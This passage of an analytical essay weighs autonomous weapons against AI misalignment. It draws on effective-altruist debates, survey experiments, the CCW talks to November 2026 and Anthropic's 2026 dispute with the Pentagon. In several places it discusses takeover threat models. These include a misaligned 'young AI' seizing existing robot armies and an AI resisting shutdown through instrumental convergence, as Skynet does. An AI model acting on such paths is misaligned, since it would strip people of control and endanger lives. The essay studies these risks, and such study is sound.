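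The best evidence on whether one worry about AI displaces another comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present problems, in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities. Concern about present harms stayed high even after people had read dramatic warnings, which counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. But the reverse effect is still possible. A frightening film about drones might distract people from misalignment, because present harms are familiar and misalignment is abstract.

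A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups:

- One watches *Slaughterbots*.
- One watches an equally tense film about a danger that has nothing to do with AI, which would show whether fear alone changes the answers.
- One watches a neutral film.
- One reads the story of *Slaughterbots* as a long text.

Text matters because video may be no better at changing opinion. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) found that an AI-generated video changed policy preferences no more than a long text did, though both changed them more than a short text.

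The first question afterwards should be open, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" Participants could then rate several dangers in random order, including misalignment, described without mentioning weapons. Finally, they could divide a fixed sum of money between charities working on each danger. Someone can rate every danger as more serious after a frightening film, but can give more to one charity only by giving less to another. Willingness to act can also differ from concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while jobs and children had the most.

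The researcher should also ask viewers whether the drones in the film did what their owners wanted. Viewers who answer no have misread the film as a story about machines rebelling, when its drones obey their owners. If concern about misalignment rose only among these viewers, the film would have raised it through a misunderstanding.

If concern about weapons reduces concern about misalignment, people who watched *Slaughterbots* should mention misalignment less often, or give less money to work on it, than people who watched the other films. If concern spreads from one danger to the other, they should mention it more often or give more. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts. Each group might need about 1,600 people, three times as many as in each half of Carpenter's sample, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share who mention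 a danger.

Such an experiment would still test today's viewers, many of whom have used chatbots and seen footage of drones in Ukraine. They may react to the film differently from people who saw it in 2017.

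## Arguments over whether the weapons issue helped or obscured concern about misalignment

Much of the argument about whether autonomous weapons helped or harmed concern about misalignment took place within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. Many of its members already worried about advanced AI, but they disagreed about whether weapons deserved any of their time. Kyle Bogosian (2017) argued against a ban in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, a post on the movement's online forum. Aguirre (2020) made FLI's case for a treaty in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He wrote that he had never seen the sceptics' argument set out in detail, and a reader pointed him to Bogosian's post.

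Other people complained that pictures of killer robots made misalignment seem silly. Later, some complained that talk of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) had drawn attention away from weapons.

### Two different mechanisms

| | Autonomous weapons | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the harm | Usually the person who orders the attack | Nobody |
| What goes wrong | The weapon obeys someone with bad aims, or mistakes a civilian for a fighter | The system pursues a goal that nobody meant to give it |
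| Whether a weapon is needed | Yes | No, since hacking or manipulating people might be enough |
| Main remedy | A treaty, human control over attacks, limits on sales | Research on making AI do what people intend, testing, limits on the most capable systems |

The drones in *Slaughterbots* kill the people their owners choose. Solving misalignment would therefore not prevent the film's attacks, and it might make the drones more reliable. Similarly, a treaty could abolish every autonomous weapon without making general-purpose AI any more likely to do what its makers want.

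Restrictions on hardware can also address one danger without addressing the other. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in swarms. Its manufacturer lists an onboard computer that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls on AI chips began at 4,800 trillion. Restricting the most powerful chips might slow the development of very capable AI, but it would hardly affect a drone like this.

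### Where the two dangers overlap

A commander might tell a weapon to attack any vehicle with the heat signature of an armoured carrier. If a bus has a similar signature, the weapon attacks the bus, following its instructions but doing something the commander never wanted. People worry about the same gap between instructions and intentions in advanced AI. The bus attack is a much smaller problem, because the weapon has no plans of its own and will not resist being switched off.

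Aguirre thought the gap might be wider in weapons than in any other use of AI, because killing enemies is so much easier than killing only those whom the law allows. He also described a dilemma about obedience. A weapon that can refuse an order to commit a massacre might also refuse a lawful order, or an order to stop, leaving people with an armed machine they could not correct. But a weapon that always obeys removes the protection that reluctant soldiers provide, a loss that *Losing Humanity* had warned about in its discussion of dictators. Misalignment researchers face the same choice between a system that always obeys and one that acts on its own judgement.

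The second overlap is that people could lose control of systems that act faster than they can respond. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another drove American share prices down by around 10% within minutes, and prices recovered in less than an hour. A commenter on *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* imagined a military equivalent, in which American and Chinese weapons start a war because of some mistake, kill 100 million people and stop just as suddenly.

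Bogosian answered that this would require machines in charge of whole campaigns, which he did not expect soon. The commenter pointed out that finance had already automated to that extent under competitive pressure. Bogosian replied that armies adopt automation slowly. He wrote that tanks with automatic loaders had existed for more than half a century, but most industrialised countries still did not use them.

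Aguirre explained why competition might make armed machines harder to control as they improve. An army wants its own weapons to be predictable. But once weapons fight other weapons, an enemy can exploit any behaviour it can predict, so designers have a reason to give their machines more room to improvise and to make them faster than the enemy's. Such machines could react to each other in ways nobody foresaw, too quickly for anyone to intervene. Of the three overlaps, this one comes closest to the fear about advanced AI, because a war could start without anyone intending it.

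The third argument is that in an arms race, competitors who fear coming second may neglect safety, whether they are building drones or general-purpose AI. One commenter on Bogosian's post added that the more AI matters to armies, the harder it becomes for governments to share information about it. Bogosian replied that navies' secrecy about warship designs does not make cruise ships less safe.

Lee Sharkey, another commenter, thought people were confusing an AI arms race, in which countries continually compete to field better systems, with a "race to the finish", in which they compete to build the first AI that matches human abilities in general. Sharkey argued that ordinary weapons could become less safe in an arms race even if a race to the finish never took place.

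How much a weapons treaty would slow the second race depends on who is competing in it. In 2017 Bogosian wrote that no military was at the cutting edge of AI and that the best research came from universities and companies. By 2026 the Pentagon was buying general models from Google and others, which fits his description. But it means armies now want the same systems that worry misalignment researchers, so the two races are harder to separate than they were.

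### FLI's reasons for pressing both causes

Russell opposed the weapons because of how many people they could kill, which did not depend on misalignment. Aguirre linked the two issues, arguing that governing powerful AI will require rival governments to agree on what they may hand over to machines, and that learning to do this will take time. Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has drawn up AI principles, leave out military questions so that members can agree more easily. Yet military rivalry would be central to the most dangerous kind of AI race. Weapons therefore offered governments a chance to practise reaching agreements on military AI, on a subject where most AI researchers and much of the public already favoured limits.

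Developers tend to assume that AI will do what they want by default, as most engineered products do. He also hoped that if military planners learned from weapons that this assumption is unsafe, their caution might spread to other powerful systems.

The Future of Life Institute gave the link to alignment much less time when it addressed a general audience. In one podcast episode on autonomous weapons, it spent more than an hour on the weapons themselves and under four minutes on whether regulating them matters for alignment.

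Aguirre's other two arguments would justify work on weapons even if nobody worried about misalignment. One, like Russell's, is that some autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction. Aguirre assumed that a small armed drone could cost $100 to make, that half the drones would kill their targets, and that delivery would double the cost. On those assumptions, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. A nuclear strike on central San Francisco might kill about 200,000 people, but nuclear weapons cost billions to develop. His estimate depends on the same disputed assumptions about production and defences as the film.

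The remaining argument concerns war between great powers. Suppose a war would kill *N* soldiers and has a probability *p* of leading to a nuclear war that kills *M* people. The expected number of deaths is *N* + *pM*. If machines replace the soldiers but raise the probability to *q*, the expected number is *qM*. The machines then cost more lives than they save whenever

(*q* − *p*) × *M* > *N*.

Aguirre simplifies the algebra slightly differently, but his conclusion holds. He puts *N* at tens of thousands at most and *M* at one to seven billion. If the machines would save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill one billion people, the machines do more harm than good once they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 20,000.

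In a 2020 reply, Bogosian calculated that if automation cut deaths in conflicts involving states by 25%, from about 87,000 a year, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. He suggested middle estimates of a 10% chance of nuclear war and four billion deaths if it happened. He conceded that even a rise in that chance from 10% to 11% would outweigh the lives saved, but he thought assuming a rise of that size was too pessimistic.

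His figures, however, imply that the harm would exceed the benefit if the risk rose from 10% to just 10.02%. Bogosian came to agree that escalation mattered more than the lives machines might save directly. He still doubted that autonomous weapons would make escalation more likely, since a government that has lost only machines has less reason to retaliate. If he is right, the same arithmetic becomes a strong argument for the weapons. The conclusion depends on whether they raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, and neither man had data on that.

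### Bogosian's case against a ban

Bogosian wrote in response to the company heads' letter of August 2017. He had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he had just begun a research proposal for the US Army Research Office, though he said this had not influenced his views.

He answered the moral objection from experience. Soldiers memorise rules about when they may use force, and they often fire at positions rather than individuals. In an artillery strike, one person reports the target, others check it and a crew fires, and nobody in the chain considers whether the killing is moral. He argued that if killing by machine is wrong because no individual deliberates, much killing by soldiers is wrong for the same reason.

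Bogosian addressed the fear that robots would make war more common with a model from a paper he had written as an undergraduate. It assumes that half of those killed in war are civilians. Under that assumption, robots increase total deaths only if governments regard the difference between losing soldiers and losing equally capable machines as more than a third of the whole burden of war. He thought total deaths could rise or fall, and that opponents needed a clearer case before putting effort into a ban. He also noted that remotely piloted vehicles would spare soldiers just as well.

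He argued that a misaligned superintelligent system would not need autonomous weapons. It could manipulate people, hack, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so keeping such weapons out of its reach would make little difference.

This argument is convincing only for a system so capable that existing armies are irrelevant to it. Turchin imagines a weaker "young AI" that has not had time to invent anything better and takes over the robots it finds. In a comment quoted by skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called controlling the military a central example of the influence that misaligned systems might gain. A ready-made robot army would be useful to such systems, although an AI could also gain military power by issuing convincing orders to soldiers.

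Some people at the time drew the opposite conclusion from Bogosian's. *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?*, a blog post written on the day of the company heads' letter, describes keeping lethal weapons from a smarter-than-human AI as "a really, really big deal". Its author had come to worry about advanced AI through books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and wondered whether the weapons issue needed a public movement. Concern about misalignment had led to concern about weapons, while FLI hoped people would move in the other direction.

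Bogosian also argued that a battlefield machine able to reason as well as a soldier would be just as suspicious of strange or unlawful orders. He assumed that such a machine would also care about the law. Nobody can yet guarantee that an advanced AI will care about what its makers intended, and this was the problem that worried the other side.

He argued more convincingly that methods for making military AI safe might later help elsewhere, because armies need reliable weapons and are closely watched by ethics panels and international observers. That would depend largely on how open the armies were, since researchers outside the military cannot learn much from tests they never see. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about how autonomous their weapons are.

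A commenter on Bogosian's post raised a danger that both sides had mostly neglected. A president who loses an election might refuse to leave while still holding the command codes for an "invincible robot army", which would stop human guards from removing the president. Bogosian first replied that machines capable of leading large formations would probably have general intelligence, so people could demand that they have a decent moral compass. In a later, longer post, he wrote that critics should turn from accidents and moral dilemmas to who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, though he still opposed campaigning for a ban.

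### Would a treaty help to govern advanced AI?

Aguirre's post also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where misalignment has long been a main subject. Two critics there, whom Aguirre calls Ben and Oliver, shared his concern about advanced AI but doubted that a weapons treaty would reduce the danger.

Ben expected a treaty to achieve little even against the weapons. If it required a human in the loop, that person might simply approve the machine's decisions. He compared the task to banning fake news from social media feeds, which sounds simple but is hard to write as a rule. He wanted to see a workable proposal before a campaign. Aguirre agreed that outlawing fake news would not work, but said that the experts FLI had brought together to discuss weapons had come up with many good ideas.

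Aguirre proposed something narrower than a general ban. He wanted governments to begin by prohibiting weapons that are easy to abuse and of little use to major powers, such as slaughterbots, while leaving missile defences alone. Other autonomous weapons could be subject to rules on tracking, sales and human control. This answers some of Ben's objection, because inspectors can recognise a small class of weapons more easily than they can judge how carefully an officer approved a strike. But wars like the one in Ukraine have since given armies strong reasons to want small, cheap attack drones.

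Ben also questioned whether the lessons from weapons would carry over. He put the chance at 30% or more that the first sufficiently powerful AI would come from efforts to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, in which case treaties about warfare might be the wrong tool. Aguirre accepted that the weapons precedent would then matter less, and work at bodies like the OECD would matter more. Since nobody knew which scenario would occur, he thought it sensible to prepare for several.

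Bogosian, commenting on the same essay elsewhere, objected to the precedent a total ban would set, because people who want AI developed safely need practice at setting standards and a ban would teach them only how to forbid things. He also expected governments to agree more easily on civilian AI or supercomputing. Aguirre answered that almost nobody was demanding a treaty on those subjects, so an agreement there would prove little. He preferred the comparison with the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons. Bogosian thought a deal on AI weapons looked fairly easy in 2020 but would become harder as the weapons became more useful. The slow progress in Geneva since then fits his prediction better than Aguirre's description of the weapons as the easiest possible win.

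The critics also feared that the campaign would use up the goodwill from companies and governments that later efforts on misalignment would need. Ben was concerned about relations between regulators and the people they regulate. If AI companies' first experience of regulation was a costly and pointless rule about military software, he argued, they would resist the next rule, even a good one. Aguirre knew of no reason to think the supply of goodwill was fixed. His intuition was that one agreement makes the next easier by creating precedents and procedures, but he admitted that politicians may have limited political capital and that he could be wrong.

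Oliver argued that because the same people worked on both weapons and alignment, poor judgement about weapons would make others less willing to believe them about alignment. He believed most regulation did more harm than good, and he had seen no evidence that FLI had seriously asked whether regulating weapons might backfire. He also disliked its "viral campaigns with satirical videos and dramatic presentation".

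Aguirre replied that armies would have policies on autonomous weapons whether or not FLI took part, so the choice was between better and worse policies. He also thought arms treaties were a fairer comparison than domestic regulation. He believed the ban on biological weapons had made the world safer and kept the biotechnology industry from getting a reputation for making horrifying weapons.

Oliver's argument has an advantage over Ben's because it does not assume that anything is in fixed supply. A reputation can grow or shrink, and someone could study whether officials who dealt with FLI on weapons later took the group more or less seriously on advanced AI. Oliver offered his own loss of trust as evidence, but he was a well-informed critic with strong views on regulation, and diplomats might have reacted differently.

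### The *Terminator* complaint

In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote about the risks of advanced AI, discussed them on the policy podcast *The Weeds*. The host played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether this could really happen. Piper answered that AI risk does not look much like the film, and that work on it "has been sort of damaged" by stories in which robots come to loathe humanity and shoot everyone. She said that people who think of those stories will find the whole subject ridiculous.

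skluug, who transcribed the exchange, quotes a similar complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on misalignment. In 2018 Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

skluug thinks the comparison is fair. In the films, Skynet does not hate anyone. It decides that people are a threat, and when its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fights back. Writers on misalignment expect something similar from a capable system with almost any goal, because it cannot achieve the goal if somebody turns it off. They call this instrumental convergence. Someone who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* and then describes machines exterminating humanity will only confuse people, skluug argues.

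Films may even help build political support for addressing a risk. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention around the time American politicians began to support the search for dangerous asteroids. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. A comet had also recently struck Jupiter, so the films may have had little to do with the politicians' support.

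Piper and skluug disagree more about presentation than about the danger. Part of their disagreement is factual, and an experiment could test whether mentioning the film makes listeners take misalignment less seriously. Carpenter found that the name "killer robots" did not make people take autonomous weapons less seriously, but nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for misalignment. In the 2018 American survey, after reading a description of value alignment, people rated it about as important as weapons. This suggests the films had not made the idea seem absurd to most people, at least when a pollster explained it without mentioning robots.

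Even if Piper was right about the imagery, the weapons campaign is only partly to blame, because reporters were using that imagery years before the campaign began. Neither she nor Yudkowsky mentioned the campaign in these remarks. *Slaughterbots* did less to encourage this mistake, because its drones obey orders. But it might have led viewers to think, also mistakenly, that the danger of AI depends entirely on who gives the orders.

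### The complaint that superintelligence overshadowed weapons

By 2024, some critics of military AI thought superintelligence was getting too much attention. An interviewer for IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked Joy Buolamwini, an AI researcher known for showing that face-detection software often failed on dark-skinned women, whether superintelligent AI posed an existential risk. She replied that the "x-risk" she was concerned about was being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She named autonomous weapons first, then AI that kills people slowly by keeping them from health care, housing and economic opportunity.

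Buolamwini took a term that others reserved for the end of humanity and applied it to harms that individual people already suffer. She did not say that talk of superintelligence had taken attention from weapons. Her answer shows that a person can be concerned about weapons but uninterested in superintelligence, so the two concerns do not always reinforce each other.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote that autonomous weapons had lately received "comparatively little attention" next to the risks of superintelligent AI, even though the danger from weapons depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. They mention recent warnings about advanced AI but do not count articles, speeches or research papers, so their claim about attention is an impression. It is plausible for 2024, after chatbots had made general AI a leading news story.

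Their second claim is stronger. They generously assume that autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Such weapons could still make wars more common, as the campaign had feared. Weaker countries, unable to kill the attacker's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Better software would worsen the problem because more capable machines can replace more soldiers. These risks don't require superintelligence or misalignment.

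Depending on fewer assumptions makes a danger more likely, but not larger. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a small chance of killing everyone can accept everything Simmons-Elfder and colleagues write about weapons and still put misalignment first. Someone who thinks that chance is negligible, or who gives more weight to people already in danger, will put weapons first. Measuring how much attention each issue gets would not settle this disagreement, which is about probabilities and values.

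The same paper warns that a public backlash against autonomous weapons could lead to limits on AI research in general. If so, worry about one use of AI can spread to others, which fits poorly with the idea that concern about one danger grows only by reducing concern about another.

### When drone swarms could threaten humanity

Turchin reports that some people in AI safety called weapons a "distraction" from superintelligence, and cites Bogosian. That is a loose summary, since Bogosian argued that opposing the weapons was a waste of effort and might be a mistake, and did not say that the issue drew the public away from misalignment. Turchin turned the objections into conditions, asking what would have to be true for drone swarms to become a global catastrophe:

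- General AI arrives late compared with simpler AI and manufacturing, which leaves time for someone to build the swarms.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at under $10 each and perhaps under $1.
- Defences fall behind.
- An arms race or world war leads governments to build swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

A small battery-powered drone flies only a kilometre or two. Turchin thinks global coverage would need drones that can travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps carried by larger aircraft.

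Turchin derives the price condition by rounding the world's population up to ten billion and assuming that each drone kills one person. At $30 each, the price of a cheap consumer drone in 2018, the swarm would cost $300 billion, excluding weapons and delivery. He assumes a superpower would spend at most $100 billion, which allows $10 per drone. The small attack drones used in Ukraine cost at least a few hundred dollars each, though they carry larger weapons than are needed to kill one person.

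Turchin puts the chance of extinction through drone swarms at about 1%, but does not explain how he arrived at the figure or say what period it covers. It is best read as "possible but unlikely". He thinks it much more likely that drones would be used alongside nuclear and biological weapons in a world war, with each kind of weapon reaching people the others miss.

His first condition makes the two dangers partial alternatives. If superintelligence comes soon, nobody will have had time to build billions of drones, and if it comes late, the drones might arrive first. But he also describes how they could combine. An AI would have to be extraordinarily capable to destroy humanity from scratch, while a standing robot army would need only a short program telling it to find people, kill them and repeat. Such an army would lower the level of intelligence at which a misaligned system, or a hacker,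 becomes dangerous to everyone. On this view, limiting robot armies would be a small part of the work on misalignment.

### What is in limited supply

The claim that one issue distracts from the other holds only if the two compete for something scarce, and people who make the claim seldom say what that is.

Money and staff are certainly limited. FLI could not spend the same dollar on both *Slaughterbots* and alignment research, and Bogosian's complaint that it had devoted "nontrivial effort" to weapons was about this tradeoff. But how much the weapons campaign took away from work on misalignment depends on what would have happened without it. A donor moved by the film might never have paid for alignment research, and a campaigner experienced in disarmament could not simply switch to machine learning. FLI's accounts could show how much it spent on each cause, but not what its donors and staff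 would have done otherwise.

The case that weapons and misalignment compete for public attention is weaker. Neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor Crépel and Cardon's article counts showed one worry about AI displacing another, though neither study tested whether publicity about weapons reduces concern about misalignment. Front-page space is limited on any given day, but editors can run more stories about AI when readers become interested.

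Political goodwill is the hardest to judge. Ben thought a campaign would use it up, and Aguirre thought success would create more. Both could be right, because a treaty that worked might make officials more confident about the next one, while years of fruitless meetings might tire them of the whole subject. A researcher could test this by tracking how the diplomats and officials who worked on weapons voted and argued when advanced AI came up.

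In 2018 Turchin was answering people who thought weapons distracted from superintelligence, but by 2024 Simmons-Edler and colleagues thought superintelligence was getting far more attention than weapons. If the two issues compete for attention, the amount of weapons coverage, not just its share of AI news, should have fallen as coverage of superintelligence rose after 2022.

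## Whether the weapons campaign set a precedent for governing powerful AI

In 2020 Aguirre presented autonomous weapons as a subject on which governments could practise reaching agreement before dealing with more powerful AI. By late 2026 governments had been discussing these weapons for more than twelve years. A treaty would be the best evidence that he was right, because later negotiators could copy its definitions and inspection methods. Weaker evidence would be people, terms or company rules that had moved from the weapons debate into the governance of AI in general.

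Two events in 2026 help to test whether the weapons campaign set a precedent. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to shut it out of defence work. Later, in November, the CCW's members held a review conference that many governments had hoped would start treaty negotiations.

### The talks from 2014 to 2025

Governments came to the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, just to exchange views. In most of the later stages, they agreed to slightly more than they had before.

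| Year | Forum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | CCW | Three informal meetings of experts |
| 2016 | CCW review conference | A formal expert group, which first met in November 2017 |
| 2019 | CCW | Eleven guiding principles, which are not binding |
| 2021 | CCW review conference | A mandate to consider proposals |
| 2023 | CCW | A mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind |
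| 2023 | UN General Assembly | First resolution, adopted by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views |
| 2024 | UN General Assembly | Second resolution, adopted by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, leading to consultations in New York in May 2025 |

None of these results requires a government to give up a weapon. The 2019 principles affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, two points that hardly any delegation wanted to deny. The 2023 mandate left open whether the "instrument" would be a treaty or only a political declaration, so governments could accept it whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one.

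Supporters of a treaty went to the General Assembly because it decides by vote. Russia voted against both resolutions but could not stop either. Both passed by large majorities, but a vote for more discussion commits a government to very little. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but opposed a mandate for a binding treaty three years later.

### The review conference of November 2026

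António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that governments start negotiating one, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By midweek the campaign had counted 98 supporters, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia and the United States, which are both developing such weapons, wanted fewer constraints.

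Russia also used the rules of procedure, objecting on the first day to the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) includes the personal view of Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said delegates spent the whole week in informal talks. Rauf blamed Russia for the dispute but said many delegations had also come to see the EU as disruptive in arms control meetings.

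In the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the 128 member states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They reached this wording by removing terms that some states would not accept. In an interview carried by The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Guterres had asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", but Rauf said negotiators dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted.

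The consensus rule therefore affected the result well before the final decision. Nobody had to veto a treaty in public, because the text no longer included a commitment to one. The rule will also apply to the next two years of work, so any member can still block the instrument in 2028 or accept it only as a non-binding declaration.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, thought governments had merely put off the problem for two more years.

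Nakamitsu had a point, since governments had moved from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting it. Thöni expects the work to establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones governments could allow under regulation. But governments had disagreed in 2021 about whether the rules should bind them, and five years later they still hadn't settled the question. By then armies also had much better reasons to want the weapons.

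Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of a cluster munitions ban did for the treaty they concluded in 2008. Rauf thinks they are increasingly prepared to do so if the next two years produce nothing. The cluster munitions ban at least made the weapons less respectable, even among some governments that never signed it.

However, this route would be a poor model for powerful AI. Cluster munitions do most of their harm where armies drop them, so each country that gives them up makes some difference. The most capable AI models come from a handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China. A treaty that neither country joined would leave nearly all of those companies free to keep developing such models.

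### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

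That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

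Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night, according to *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026).

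The formal designation followed in early March. It barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's own work and from contractors' work for it. Amodei wrote that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. The argument was therefore more about who makes the rules than about any planned weapon. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that authority over the armed forces belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

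This objection has some merit. Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president, and an army cannot easily plan around a supplier that might change its terms. Amodei accepted that private companies do not make military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The objection justifies buying AI from someone else, but it does not explain why the government also tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

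### Two courts, two results

The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures during the case. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, and had acted without giving the company a chance to respond.

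The government weakened its own case. The district court found that immediately after the ban, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law. It refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it in September by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued the ruling would let the government punish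 companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. One designation against Anthropic was therefore still in force at the start of December, although one court had ruled in the company's favour.

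Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. The next day, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was about to move the rest. As with Google and Project Maven in 2018, the military work continued with other suppliers.

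The dispute brought Anthropic public attention. After the Pentagon's decision, Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time, according to figures Liang cites. Some of the new users may have approved of the two exceptions, but others may simply have seen the company's name in the news.

### Reliability, misalignment and law

Amodei's main reason for the weapons exception was that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough". This is partly an argument about misalignment, because misalignment is one way a system can be unreliable. A model controlling a drone might have the right goal but mistake an ambulance for an armoured car. Another model, told by an officer to stop the shelling from a village, might see the situation correctly but decide that the quickest way is to destroy the village, which the officer never wanted. Only the second failure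 is misalignment, but an army would call both models unreliable, and Amodei's statement does not distinguish between them.

Anthropic was more specific in court. Drawing on the company's evidence, Lin accepted in her order that the outputs of models such as Claude may "diverge from the goals" of their trainers. She added that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* from March contains almost the same passage. This is close to the definition of misalignment, and it appears among the background facts of a case about weapons. But Lin decided the case on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the secretary's powers, and she could have ruled the same way if Claude had been perfectly aligned.

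The company also had reasons unrelated to the behaviour of its models, and the balance differed between the two exceptions:

| | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass domestic surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Technical reason | Claude might make a mistake that kills soldiers or civilians | Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended |
| Ethical or legal reason | Machines lack the critical judgement of trained troops, and proper oversight does not yet exist | It is incompatible with democratic values, and the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible |
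| Would better AI remove the objection? | Largely | Hardly, since better AI makes surveillance easier |

The objection to surveillance is mainly ethical and legal. As an example, Amodei said the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The model would do harm by following its orders exactly, as would the obedient robots that Human Rights Watch feared a dictator would use and the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

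The weapons exception only partly resembles the campaign's position. Human Rights Watch wanted a permanent ban. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models reliable enough, but the Pentagon did not accept. Anthropic's objection would therefore mostly no longer apply once the models improved. Rosert and Sauer had warned campaigners about this weakness.

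The government also worried about models that do not do what their users want. It first argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to Claude after delivery and interfere with it. It later backed away from this, because Anthropic undisputedly had no such access, and argued instead that it could not trust the company "to ensure the integrity of its models". Both sides agreed that an armed force should not depend on software that might pursue aims other than the force's own. But the Pentagon was worried that Anthropic might sabotage a model to serve the company's aims, while Anthropic was worried that a model might pursue aims nobody had chosen.

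### What supports the precedent claim

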